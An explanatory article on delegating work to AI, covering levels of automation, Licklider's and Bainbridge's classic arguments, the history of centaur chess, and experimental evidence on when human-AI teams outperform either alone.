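# Delegating complex tasks to AI: forecasts, collaborative interfaces and the evidence on joint work

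## What it means to hand a task to a machine

Delegating a task to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a machine carry out the task, choose the method or choose the goal in place of a person. People have delegated arithmetic to calculators and level flight to autopilots for decades. AI agents are a newer development. They start from an instruction in ordinary language and use tools to run code or browse the web over many steps, and they manage longer and harder tasks each year. Whether people will hand those tasks over and whether they should stay involved when they do are separate questions. A company may drop a human reviewer who catches mistakes because reviewing is expensive, or keep one who mostly adds mistakes for legal reasons.

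### A market report under four arrangements

Suppose a maker of electric bicycles is considering selling in Portugal and gives an analyst a week to write a report on the market. She has to find sales figures, reconcile those that were counted differently, estimate how many bicycles the company could sell, and recommend whether to enter the market.

In the simplest arrangement, she uses the AI as a tool. She decides to begin with import statistics, opens the files herself, and asks the AI to summarise a long trade document or complete a formula. She delegates only parts of the execution. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls a user in this position the operator, the first of five roles. It illustrates the roles with a similar request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The operator decides what to look at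 and in what order, even when the agent could have planned the work.

Alternatively, the AI drafts a plan, an estimate or a whole chapter, and the analyst accepts, edits or rejects it. The AI does much of the execution and writes the first draft of the method, but she has the final say on both. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that the work stops until a person approves or contributes. In the nearest equivalent that Feng and colleagues describe, the user as collaborator, the agent does the reading and summarising while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent runs into a paywall, it tells the user, who decides that it can skip the article.

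Under approval or supervision, the agent picks the sources, chooses how to estimate demand, runs the numbers and writes the text. Under approval, it stops to ask permission for a particular action, such as spending €400 on a dataset. This request is called an approval prompt. Under supervision, it works without stopping while the analyst watches and can step in. In both cases, the analyst has handed over execution and most of the choice of method.

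In the last arrangement, the agent sends the finished report to the sales department without anyone reviewing it first. The company may not have asked for a report either. It may have told the agent only to find new markets, leaving it to choose Portugal, decide to write a report, and define what counts as a good market. In that case, the company has delegated the goal as well. But a company can skip review without delegating the goal, as when it lets a program convert prices into euros every night, unchecked, after specifying exactly what the program should do.

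A person can also give up control of the goal earlier, without meaning to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, points out that agents interpret vague instructions, which gives them more discretion over the task. The question "Is Portugal worth entering?" leaves open whether "worth" means profit in the first year or market share in the fifth. If the analyst doesn't specify, the agent picks one, and she may never notice.

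*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more broadly, as a series of decisions that transfer authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. By that definition, an analyst who signs a report that an agent wrote has only partly delegated the work, because the analyst still answers for any mistakes.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy, the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user, is a design choice separate from what the agent can do. An agent with only a calculator can run unwatched all day, while one with a browser, a code editor and a file system can stop for feedback before every step. The researchers add that developers still focus on full automation, probably in part because the usual benchmarks score agents on finishing tasks by themselves.

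### Levels of automation

Engineers were ranking such arrangements long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles with manipulator arms. Divers were reaching the maximum depth at which they could work, and no robot of the time could do one-of-a-kind jobs unaided, so person and computer had to divide control. Most later writers know the study's ten-level scale in the shortened wording that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. Here is the scale, shortened further and applied to the market report.

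| Level | What the computer does | Nearest arrangement for the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the decision | The analyst works alone or with a plain tool |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a short list, then a single suggestion | The AI proposes and she decides |
| 5–6 | Carries out its suggestion if she approves (5), or unless she vetoes it within a set time (6) | The AI acts under approval |
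| 7–9 | Acts, then informs her always (7), when she asks (8), or when it decides to (9) | Supervision, thinning into no review |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to her | No review |

The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the default. If an analyst is in a meeting and doesn't respond, the purchase of the dataset waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

A single scale of automation poorly describes a task whose parts are automated to different levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The bicycle company might let an agent collect every figure unsupervised, split the analysis between the agent and the analyst, and leave the analyst to make the recommendation and send the report. She formally keeps the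 decision, but she depends on figures she did not gather, and an error in collecting them will reach her recommendation unless she goes back to the sources.

Today's scales for agents descend from this work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from the undersea scale, through the levels of driving automation, to the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. The remaining three roles are the consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it leads the work; the approver, whom the agent engages only in specified risky situations; and the observer, who can only monitor. Other scales name the agent's role and leave the user's implicit. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the two kinds of scale side by side, and they use the word "consultant" differently. An AI consultant contributes only when a person calls on it, while a user who is a consultant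 advises an agent that is already running the work.

### Licklider's interim partnership

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later directed government funding of computer research, proposed a division of intellectual labour in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work between decisions, such as searching, calculating, plotting and simulating. The computers of 1960 could handle only problems that someone had fully formulated in advance, so Licklider also wanted computers to help people formulate problems, by turning up flaws in their reasoning through trial and error.

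His evidence was a log of his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of what he regarded as thinking time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had defined the speech-to-noise ratio differently, so he spent several hours calculating to make the figures comparable, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

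He admitted that this was a sample of one. The example also obscures a choice of method, because bringing six definitions into line involves choosing which one to keep. The analyst faces the same choice when six sources disagree on what counts as an electric bicycle, so a machine that settles the question for her has taken over more than clerical work.

Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he conceded that they would dominate in the distant future. But he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership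 and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

A range that wide can hardly turn out wrong, and he made the concession partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts. The forecast is worth little as a date, but its order of events is more interesting. Computers would be tools first, then partners, and would finally work alone. He qualified even his claim that people would set the goals, adding "at least in the early years".

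### Bainbridge and the leftover work

Licklider had also noticed systems whose builders aimed at full automation and fell short. The people who remained mainly did what the builders had found infeasible to automate. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, worked out the consequences for process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

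Taking over requires skills that the automation has stopped the operator from practising. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After years of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. He also takes over at a difficult time, since a process that needs manual control has probably gone wrong in some unusual way. And he knows less about its current state than a manual operator would. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

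Monitoring a machine is also hard. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the spread of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

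Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is inadequate for some decision, asking a human to judge whether the computer decided well gives that person "an impossible task". The monitor can at most check whether the result looks acceptable.

Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, automatic systems that fail obviously, and computers that make decisions using methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even at some loss of efficiency. These remedies cost money, and the most reliable systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Three decades later, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology to look for ironies that persisted.

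The argument about emergencies applies poorly to a market report, because nobody has to stabilise a report within seconds, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. The loss of practice does apply. An analyst who has not sized a market herself for two years will find it harder to see that an agent has counted the same shipments twice, and a junior who has never sized one may have no idea where to look. The impossible task also applies, to the extent that a company uses the agent because it estimates demand better than the analyst does.

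### Augmentation, synergy and the cost of checking

Whether a person should stay involved in a task depends partly on what the joint work is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards. Augmentation means that the person and the AI together perform better than the person alone. Synergy means that they perform better than either would alone. When the AI is better than the person at the task, there can be augmentation without synergy, because the combination can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

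One experiment used the same design and pool of participants, and an equally accurate AI, on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

Because the person has the final say, the combined score equals the AI's score, plus the cases in which the person corrects a wrong answer, minus those in which the person changes a correct answer to a wrong one. With hotel reviews, people spoiled 4 more answers than they corrected in every 100 cases. With birds, the AI got 27 in every 100 wrong, and people corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled. Over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (overruling it when it is right)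 both keep the combined score down. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

On average, the 106 experiments in their review showed augmentation without synergy, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report the same pattern for generative AI. Synergy is the fair standard when a company could let the AI do the job alone. When law, ethics or safety prevents full automation, augmentation may be all that matters.

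A measure of the machine's accuracy doesn't include the time and skill a person needs to check its work. Bainbridge described a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. The effort of checking can vary greatly within one market report. Adding up a column again takes seconds, tracing a sales figure to its source might take an hour, and a forecast of demand in 2030 can't be verified today.

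How hard the work is to check also determines how useful a longer time horizon is. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The four hours are the person's working time, not the model's running time, and the figure doesn't show which tasks the model will fail.

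If a task takes a person T hours, the model succeeds with probability p, and the person spends c hours checking the result and redoes failures from scratch, delegation takes an average of c + (1 − p)T hours of the person's time. This saves time only when c is less than pT. For a four-hour task at the 50 per cent horizon, where the model succeeds half the time, checking must take under two hours; at 80 per cent reliability, the limit rises to 3.2 hours. The real limit is lower, because checking can miss errors and the calculation leaves out the time spent instructing the model and the price of running it.

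Fields differ widely in whether people or machines do better alone, and in how hard it is to check the machine's work. In chess, engines are stronger than any human player, and the result is clear when the game ends. A programmer can test code in seconds, though tests can miss faults, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct.

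## Chess teams of people and engines

Chess programs, or engines, have gone from weaker than experts to far stronger than any of them, and for part of that time people competed as their partners. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of the former world champion's book, reports his estimate that machines were already better than all but the top 5 per cent of human players in 1977. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in a match. In a passage that *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (2010) reproduces, he wrote that matches between people and machines held little interest before 1994 or after 2004, because computers quickly went "from too weak to too strong".

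At León, Spain, in 1998, Kasparov tried a match in which he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer before choosing a move. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess and hoped it would produce the highest level of chess ever played, as he explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). The match ended 3–3, according to *The Rise and Fall*, an online history of the format. Because both men had computers, the score could not show whether either played better than his computer would have alone.

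### The 2005 freestyle tournament

In 2005 Playchess.com, the server of the chess company ChessBase, hosted a tournament for people, engines and any combination of them. The format was called freestyle, and its mixed teams became known as centaurs. About 50 teams entered the qualifying round. Each side had an hour for the game plus 15 seconds a move.

*Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (ChessBase, 2005), published before the semi-finals, reported that two versions of Hydra, a specialised chess machine with 16 or 32 processors, had failed to reach the last eight despite their computing power. Titled players with computers took six of the eight places. The only engine left without human help then lost to a grandmaster using a weaker machine. ChessBase tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet.

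A week later, two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the event. They beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Cramton had a US rating of 1685 and Stephen one of just under 1400, and some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, so without computers the amateurs would have had practically no chance.

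In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the winners describe their method. They had three ordinary PCs and relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. At each turn they picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience or on matching engine recommendations. Each man then explored different lines, and when one found a strong line, they compared the engines' evaluations of it.

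This let them steer the search. An engine of that period looked only a limited number of moves ahead and could miss a decisive event just beyond that limit. By playing a promising line forward and restarting the engine from the later position, the pair could see further along the few lines they cared about. They also knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain types of position.

Their preparation mattered as much in the third game of the final, which they won. Dobrov had surprised them in the first game, so they switched to a backup opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games between engines. Their sixteenth move came from a correspondence game Stephen had found. By then they had two more minutes on their clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used several of his. Seven moves later they rejected almost every engine's top choice and played a queen move that would make Dobrov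 misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns.

In his essay, Kasparov credited the pair's skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He argued that a "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The result fits that claim, but one knockout tournament is little evidence for it. Nobody tested how the grandmasters would have done with the amateurs' method. Calling the amateurs "weak" is also misleading, because their ratings measured how the two men played without help, and they were experts in the engines and in their chosen openings. Their later record suggests that playing strength still mattered. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) lists freestyle ratings for 118 regular entrants. The amateurs ranked 33rd, at 2616 after 65 games.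 The second-ranked team, at 2740 after 62 games, had two international masters, one of whom had written the engine Rybka, and usually a grandmaster as well. The 124-point gap implies that the titled team would score about two-thirds of the points in a match against the amateurs.

### Teams against unaided engines

The second freestyle tournament, in spring 2006, gave each side only 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. A team running Hydra won, Rybka's author came second with his engine, and Rybka playing alone came third, as Nickel reported in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. For the third tournament, that summer, the organisers restored the longer time limit so that people would have time to play a more constructive role.

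In June 2007, an engine called Mission Control, running alone on 32 processors, won the main stage of the sixth tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came sixth in the ten-player final later that month. One team led it into a sharp opening and launched an attack that depended on a possible sacrifice six moves away, too far ahead for the engine to detect. Mission Control resigned two moves later. Centaurs took the first four places, though a person played in only two of the fourth-placed entrant's nine games. An engine with a strong opening book (a stored library of prepared moves) played the other seven.

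The most direct comparison between teams and engines comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, whose 30 entrants could choose before each round whether to play as a centaur (a person working with an engine) or let an engine play alone. Nickel reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led unaided engines by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. Centaurs had played White, which moves first, more often than Black, and weighting the two colours equally lowers their score from 55.7 to about 54.4 per cent, an advantage of some 30 rating points. If the games were independent, two equal sides would produce a gap that large by chance roughly one time in eight.

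Centaurs scored 20 of their 24 wins with White. Nickel, the tournament director and a long-standing promoter of freestyle, inferred that they gained mainly from openings and had almost no edge when the opening gave them no advantage. An engine playing alone from a fixed opening book is predictable. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how a leading centaur prepared for such an engine after another player had beaten its French Defence. Against Cryptic, a private engine running on unusually powerful hardware, the centaurs only broke even, with 4 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws. Hardware varied across the field, so these scores don't isolate what the people contributed.

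People also lost points for their teams. They took time to operate the engines, interrupted long calculations and sometimes clicked on the wrong move. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists several such slips from the same tournament. Players could also trust the engines too much. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check in one game, but his engines rated it as a draw, and he chose a quieter move that led to a draw. In later tests, the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes to find any advantage in the check.

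*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that a centaur team won the event with 20.5 points from 29 games. A lead over engines is harder to find three years later. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a running commentary by a participant, Ozymandias, lists two entries labelled as engines with 11.5 points after 20 games and the best centaurs with 11. These were not the final standings, and Ozymandias had changed some results that he thought accidents had decided. He had also found games for which the official database gave the wrong mode of play. The table is therefore weak evidence that engines had overtaken centaurs, but it suggests that any remaining gap was small.

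### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players may take days or weeks over a move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. Jon Edwards, an American, won its 32nd world championship in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding such cases, The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one decisive result in 120 games. Edwards had spent thousands of hours trying to win another game without success.

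Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalled that he used to win by doing more research than his opponents. In one opening, a published guide and the engines of the time recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an ending that Black could draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and won from a different ending, which the engines had not searched deeply enough to judge. He wrote that engines built on neural networks had ended the period when such research could win games, and that a human's main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns.

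According to Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, around 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn, too many for the usual tie-breaks to separate the players. In November 2025 a strong tournament of 78 games began testing a scoring system in which a player who finishes a draw with more material gets three points and the opponent gets one.

### Nothing to add, or no room to show it

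Engines may have become so good that a person has nothing left to contribute, which would explain these draws. Another explanation is that play is now so close to perfect that a person's contribution, even a useful one, no longer changes the result. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side errs. If they are right, no team can beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

Draws were already becoming more common among unaided people as they made fewer mistakes.

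| Contest | Who played | Share of draws | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World championship, 1886 | People | 25% | The Spectator |
| Magnus Carlsen's five title matches | People | Over 75% | The Spectator |
| Sixth freestyle final, 2007 | Centaurs and engines | 62% | Nickel |
| Freestyle Battle, 2014 (18 rounds) | Centaurs and engines | About 67% | Nickel |
| Ultimate Challenge, 2017 (part) | Centaurs and engines | 89% | Ozymandias |
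| 32nd correspondence final, 2020–22 | People using engines | About 99%, without forfeits and slips | The Spectator |

The share of draws depends on the time limit and the players' willingness to take risks as well as their skill, which may be why Carlsen's matches had more draws than the one-hour games of 2007.

One of Edwards's games in the 32nd final favours the second explanation. Against Sergey Osipov, he worked out a four-step plan to force a pawn forward and then attack. He believed it would work, but the next step needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another route and drew. If he was right about the plan, he had seen something his engines had not, though the score doesn't show it.

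A simulation also suggests that people might still be able to help engines. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) combined Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, a far stronger engine that learned by playing against itself. The study found that such a team has high potential "in principle" to outplay both of its members. Realising that potential requires knowing when the weaker partner has the better move, which becomes harder as the gap in strength grows.

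Correspondence results can't show whether a person adds anything to an engine, because every entrant is a person using engines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that a claim of synergy needs scores for the person, the machine and the team. It doesn't call centaur chess a success or a failure, and describes a boundary that shifts as the partners change. A better test would pit centaurs against the same engine playing alone on the same hardware, from unbalanced openings that each side plays once with White and once with Black. Engine tournaments already use risky openings to avoid draws. Even so, Chessdom's *Stockfish continues to dominate computer chess, wins TCEC S14* reports that 81 of the 100 games between the two finalists were draws, so a small human contribution might take hundreds of games to detect.

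### How far the analogy goes

People have drawn general lessons from both the rise and the decline of centaurs. Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning and expects accounting, medicine and law to come under stress within a decade. According to avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, the essayist Gwern argued that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because the human would soon be only a liability. One reader objected that games with full information and a limited choice of moves don't generalise to everything people do. Gwern replied that, in that case, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have urged people to generalise from them. Gwern's reply is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't support the ten-year limit. Centaurs were still slightly ahead of unaided engines in 2014, nine years after the first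 freestyle tournament, and chess is only one case.

Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result. Moves are also easy to check, since a player who distrusts one can usually run a second engine on it for a few minutes. Some other work is similar. A computer can verify every step of a fully formalised proof, and a haulage firm can calculate the length of a proposed delivery route. In such work, a machine could plausibly leave people with little to correct. Programming is only partly similar, because somebody has to decide what the program should do.

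Unlike a chess game, the report on electric bicycles in Portugal has no fixed goal and no forecast that a second engine could check. A chess player and an engine also see the same board, so the person can contribute only better judgement or better management of the search. The analyst may have information that the agent lacks, such as a dealer's remark on the phone about unsold stock, and a doctor may notice something in the examination room that never reaches the patient's record.

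When results take a long time to check, people's bad decisions can also go unnoticed. A centaur team whose human player keeps wrongly overruling the engine will drop down the table within a few rounds. An analyst who wrongly overrules an agent's estimate of demand in Portugal may not find out for years, and may never find out if the company doesn't enter that market.

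## A comparison of 106 experiments on joint work

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. Chess tournaments rarely provided all three scores under the same conditions. The search produced 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. These papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons because many had several conditions or measures.

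The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

### The average result

Accuracy scores and completion times can't be meaningfully averaged together, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a team that scores 5 points above its comparison has a g of about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

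On average, the teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the teams would score about 6 points higher than the person and about 2 points lower than the better of the two.

The second comparison is demanding because the researchers could choose the better of the person and the AI after seeing the scores, whereas in practice someone would have to know in advance which would do better. Compared with the AI alone, whether or not it was the better of the two, the teams scored 0.30. The interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average could be zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, said that teams did not surpass AI working alone. That is a fair reading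 of an uncertain estimate, but readers could take it to mean that teams usually did worse than the AI, which the review doesn't show.

The results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular team. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of the variation in synergy comes from differences between the experiments rather than chance in sampling participants. The team beat both the person and the AI in 140 (44 per cent) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks.

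### Who is better alone

Much of the variation depends on whether the person or the AI does better alone. The table compares the teams with the better of the two in different groups of experiments.

| Group | Comparisons | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
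| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
| Published in 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

The AI working alone outperformed the human working alone in about two-thirds of the comparisons. Giving equal weight to the comparisons where the AI was better and those where the human was better would produce an average of about −0.04. The headline figure of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on which tasks and systems researchers chose.

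The reversal makes sense because people had the final say. A person who is better than the AI can ignore it and lose nothing, so any good use of its advice is a gain, while a person who is worse has to follow it almost every time just to match it. The experiment with hotel reviews and birds fits this pattern, since people were better than the AI only at birds, and that was the only task where the team beat both.

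Decision tasks asked participants to choose from a fixed set of options or give a number, while creation tasks asked for an open-ended response such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit teams because they mix parts that need human insight with routine filling-in that AI does well. The difference between the two types of task is statistically clear, but the gain on creation tasks is not, since its interval includes zero. MIT Sloan wrote that on many creative tasks teams were often better than either people or AI alone, but 34 comparisons are limited evidence for such a broad claim. In at least one creation experiment, the team did worse than people alone. Lai and colleagues (2022) had people edit an AI's summaries of posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, against 4.7 for the AI's unedited summaries and 5.8 for summaries people wrote unaided.

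### Choosing sides in a disagreement

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 yes/no questions. The person gets 80 right and the AI gets 85. Their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely. Both are then right on 68 questions, only the AI on 17, only the person on 12, and neither on 3. They disagree on the 29 questions that only one of them gets right.

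A team that keeps every agreed answer starts with 68 right. If it always follows the AI when they disagree, it adds 17 and matches the AI's own score of 85. To beat the AI, it must choose the right side in more than 17 of the 29 disagreements, or about 59 per cent, and it would score 97 if it always chose correctly. Tossing a coin would add 14.5 on average, for a score of 82.5, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. A team with no idea which answer to trust would therefore produce the same pattern as the review's average.

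What matters, then, is knowing whom to trust where the two differ. With independent errors, if the person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the team beats the AI only by choosing correctly in more than this share of disagreements:

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The threshold rises as the AI improves. If the AI gets 95 right and the person still gets 80, they disagree on 23 questions, and the AI is right on 19 of them. The person now has to find four errors among 23 disagreements without overruling too many correct answers.

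If errors on the hotel reviews and bird pictures were independent, the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what happened there. Either the person or the AI, but not both, would have been right on about 48 of every 100 hotel reviews. The team's score implies that people ended up with the right answer in about 60 per cent of those cases, while always following the AI would have given 69 per cent. For the birds, exactly one would have been right on about 36 of every 100 pictures. The team's score implies that people ended up with the right answer in about 86 per cent of those cases, compared with 61 per cent if they had always trusted themselves.

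A person can choose the wrong side through over-reliance or under-reliance on the AI. In the example with 100 questions, always following the AI loses the 12 questions that only the person would have got right, and never following it loses the 17 that only the AI gets right. Vaccaro and colleagues cite evidence that some people treat the AI's suggestions as strong guidelines and look no further, while others ignore them because they dislike automation. Persuading the second group to trust the AI more could raise their score from 80 to 85, but to score any higher they would also have to learn which of the AI's answers to reject.

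Errors may not be independent, either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a person and a machine may often make the same mistakes if they draw on the same publications, data or received ideas. If the person and the AI in the example were both wrong on 10 questions instead of 3, the person would be right on only 5 of the questions the AI got wrong. The best possible team score would fall from 97 to 90, and the team would have to choose correctly in more than 10 of 15 disagreements to beat the AI. An analyst who learned about electric bicycles from the same trade reports that her agent reads may share many of the agent's mistakes.

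### Delegation in both directions

In most of these experiments, the person saw the AI's answer before deciding. But a person who wants to save time has to choose which cases to hand over before seeing any answer. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared people who delegated to an AI with an AI that delegated to people. They ran the first experiment in 2018 and added two more in 2021.

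In the first, 449 crowdworkers classified 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals using ten labels, and earned five cents for each correct answer. One group worked alone. A second group knew how accurate the AI was and could hand it any photograph without seeing its answer, earning the same five cents if it was right. A third group classified every photograph themselves, and the researchers then used their answers to simulate the AI passing a photograph to a person whenever its confidence in its best answer was below 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of people working alone.

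| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |
| Always choosing whichever was right | 89.9% |

The option to delegate raised people's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Letting the AI delegate to people raised its accuracy by 10 points, and only 3 of the 146 pairings did worse than the AI alone. The AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On a set of photographs, its confidence averaged 76.9 per cent and it classified 77 per cent correctly.

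The last row of the table also shows whether people's errors were independent of the AI's. If they had been, at least one of the two would have been right on about 93.5 per cent of the photographs. The actual figure was 89.9 per cent, so their errors overlapped somewhat, but a team still had plenty of room to improve on the AI.

People failed to use that room for improvement because they misjudged their own ability. Among the easier photographs, they sensibly delegated the harder ones more often, but how often they delegated was unrelated to difficulty among the 41 photographs that fewer than 70 per cent of people classified correctly.

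Fügener and colleagues tested whether reluctance to use the AI might also explain the poor results, using another 453 people. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. When the researchers advised them to delegate every photograph they were not fully certain about, the share they delegated rose from 13 to 34 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 74.8 to 76.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the computer enforced the rule, accuracy reached 77.5 per cent, about what the AI achieved alone. Participants consistently delegated what they found difficult, but on the hard photographs their certainty was a poor guide to whether they were right. Fügener and colleagues say they lacked metaknowledge, meaning knowledge of what one knows.

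In one of the later experiments, the researchers lowered the resolution of the photographs. The AI's accuracy fell to 54 per cent and people's averaged 48 per cent, yet a simulated AI that delegated to people could still gain about nine points. This suggests the method can work on images harder than those the AI trained on. It doesn't show that the method would work for a language model writing a market report, where the model's confidence may be a worse guide and one task contains many judgements. Delegation by the AI also reduces people's control, because the AI decides which cases they see.

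### Why showing confidence isn't enough

Designers often display an AI's confidence next to its answer so that people can decide when to follow it. In the 2024 review, this made no significant difference to synergy. People may be bad at using the numbers, but *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that even perfectly rational partners with accurate confidence figures would have a problem.

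They assume a yes/no task in which every error counts equally. The person and the AI each give a probability that the answer is yes. Both are calibrated, meaning that when either gives a probability of 90 per cent, the answer is yes in 90 per cent of those cases. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a single answer, for example by averaging them or by following whoever is more confident.

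The theorem concerns rules that never do worse than the less accurate partner on any set of cases, a standard well short of synergy. Peng and colleagues prove that a rule meets this standard only if it essentially always follows the same partner, except possibly when the other is completely certain. Any rule that really combines the two will do worse than both on some sets of cases.

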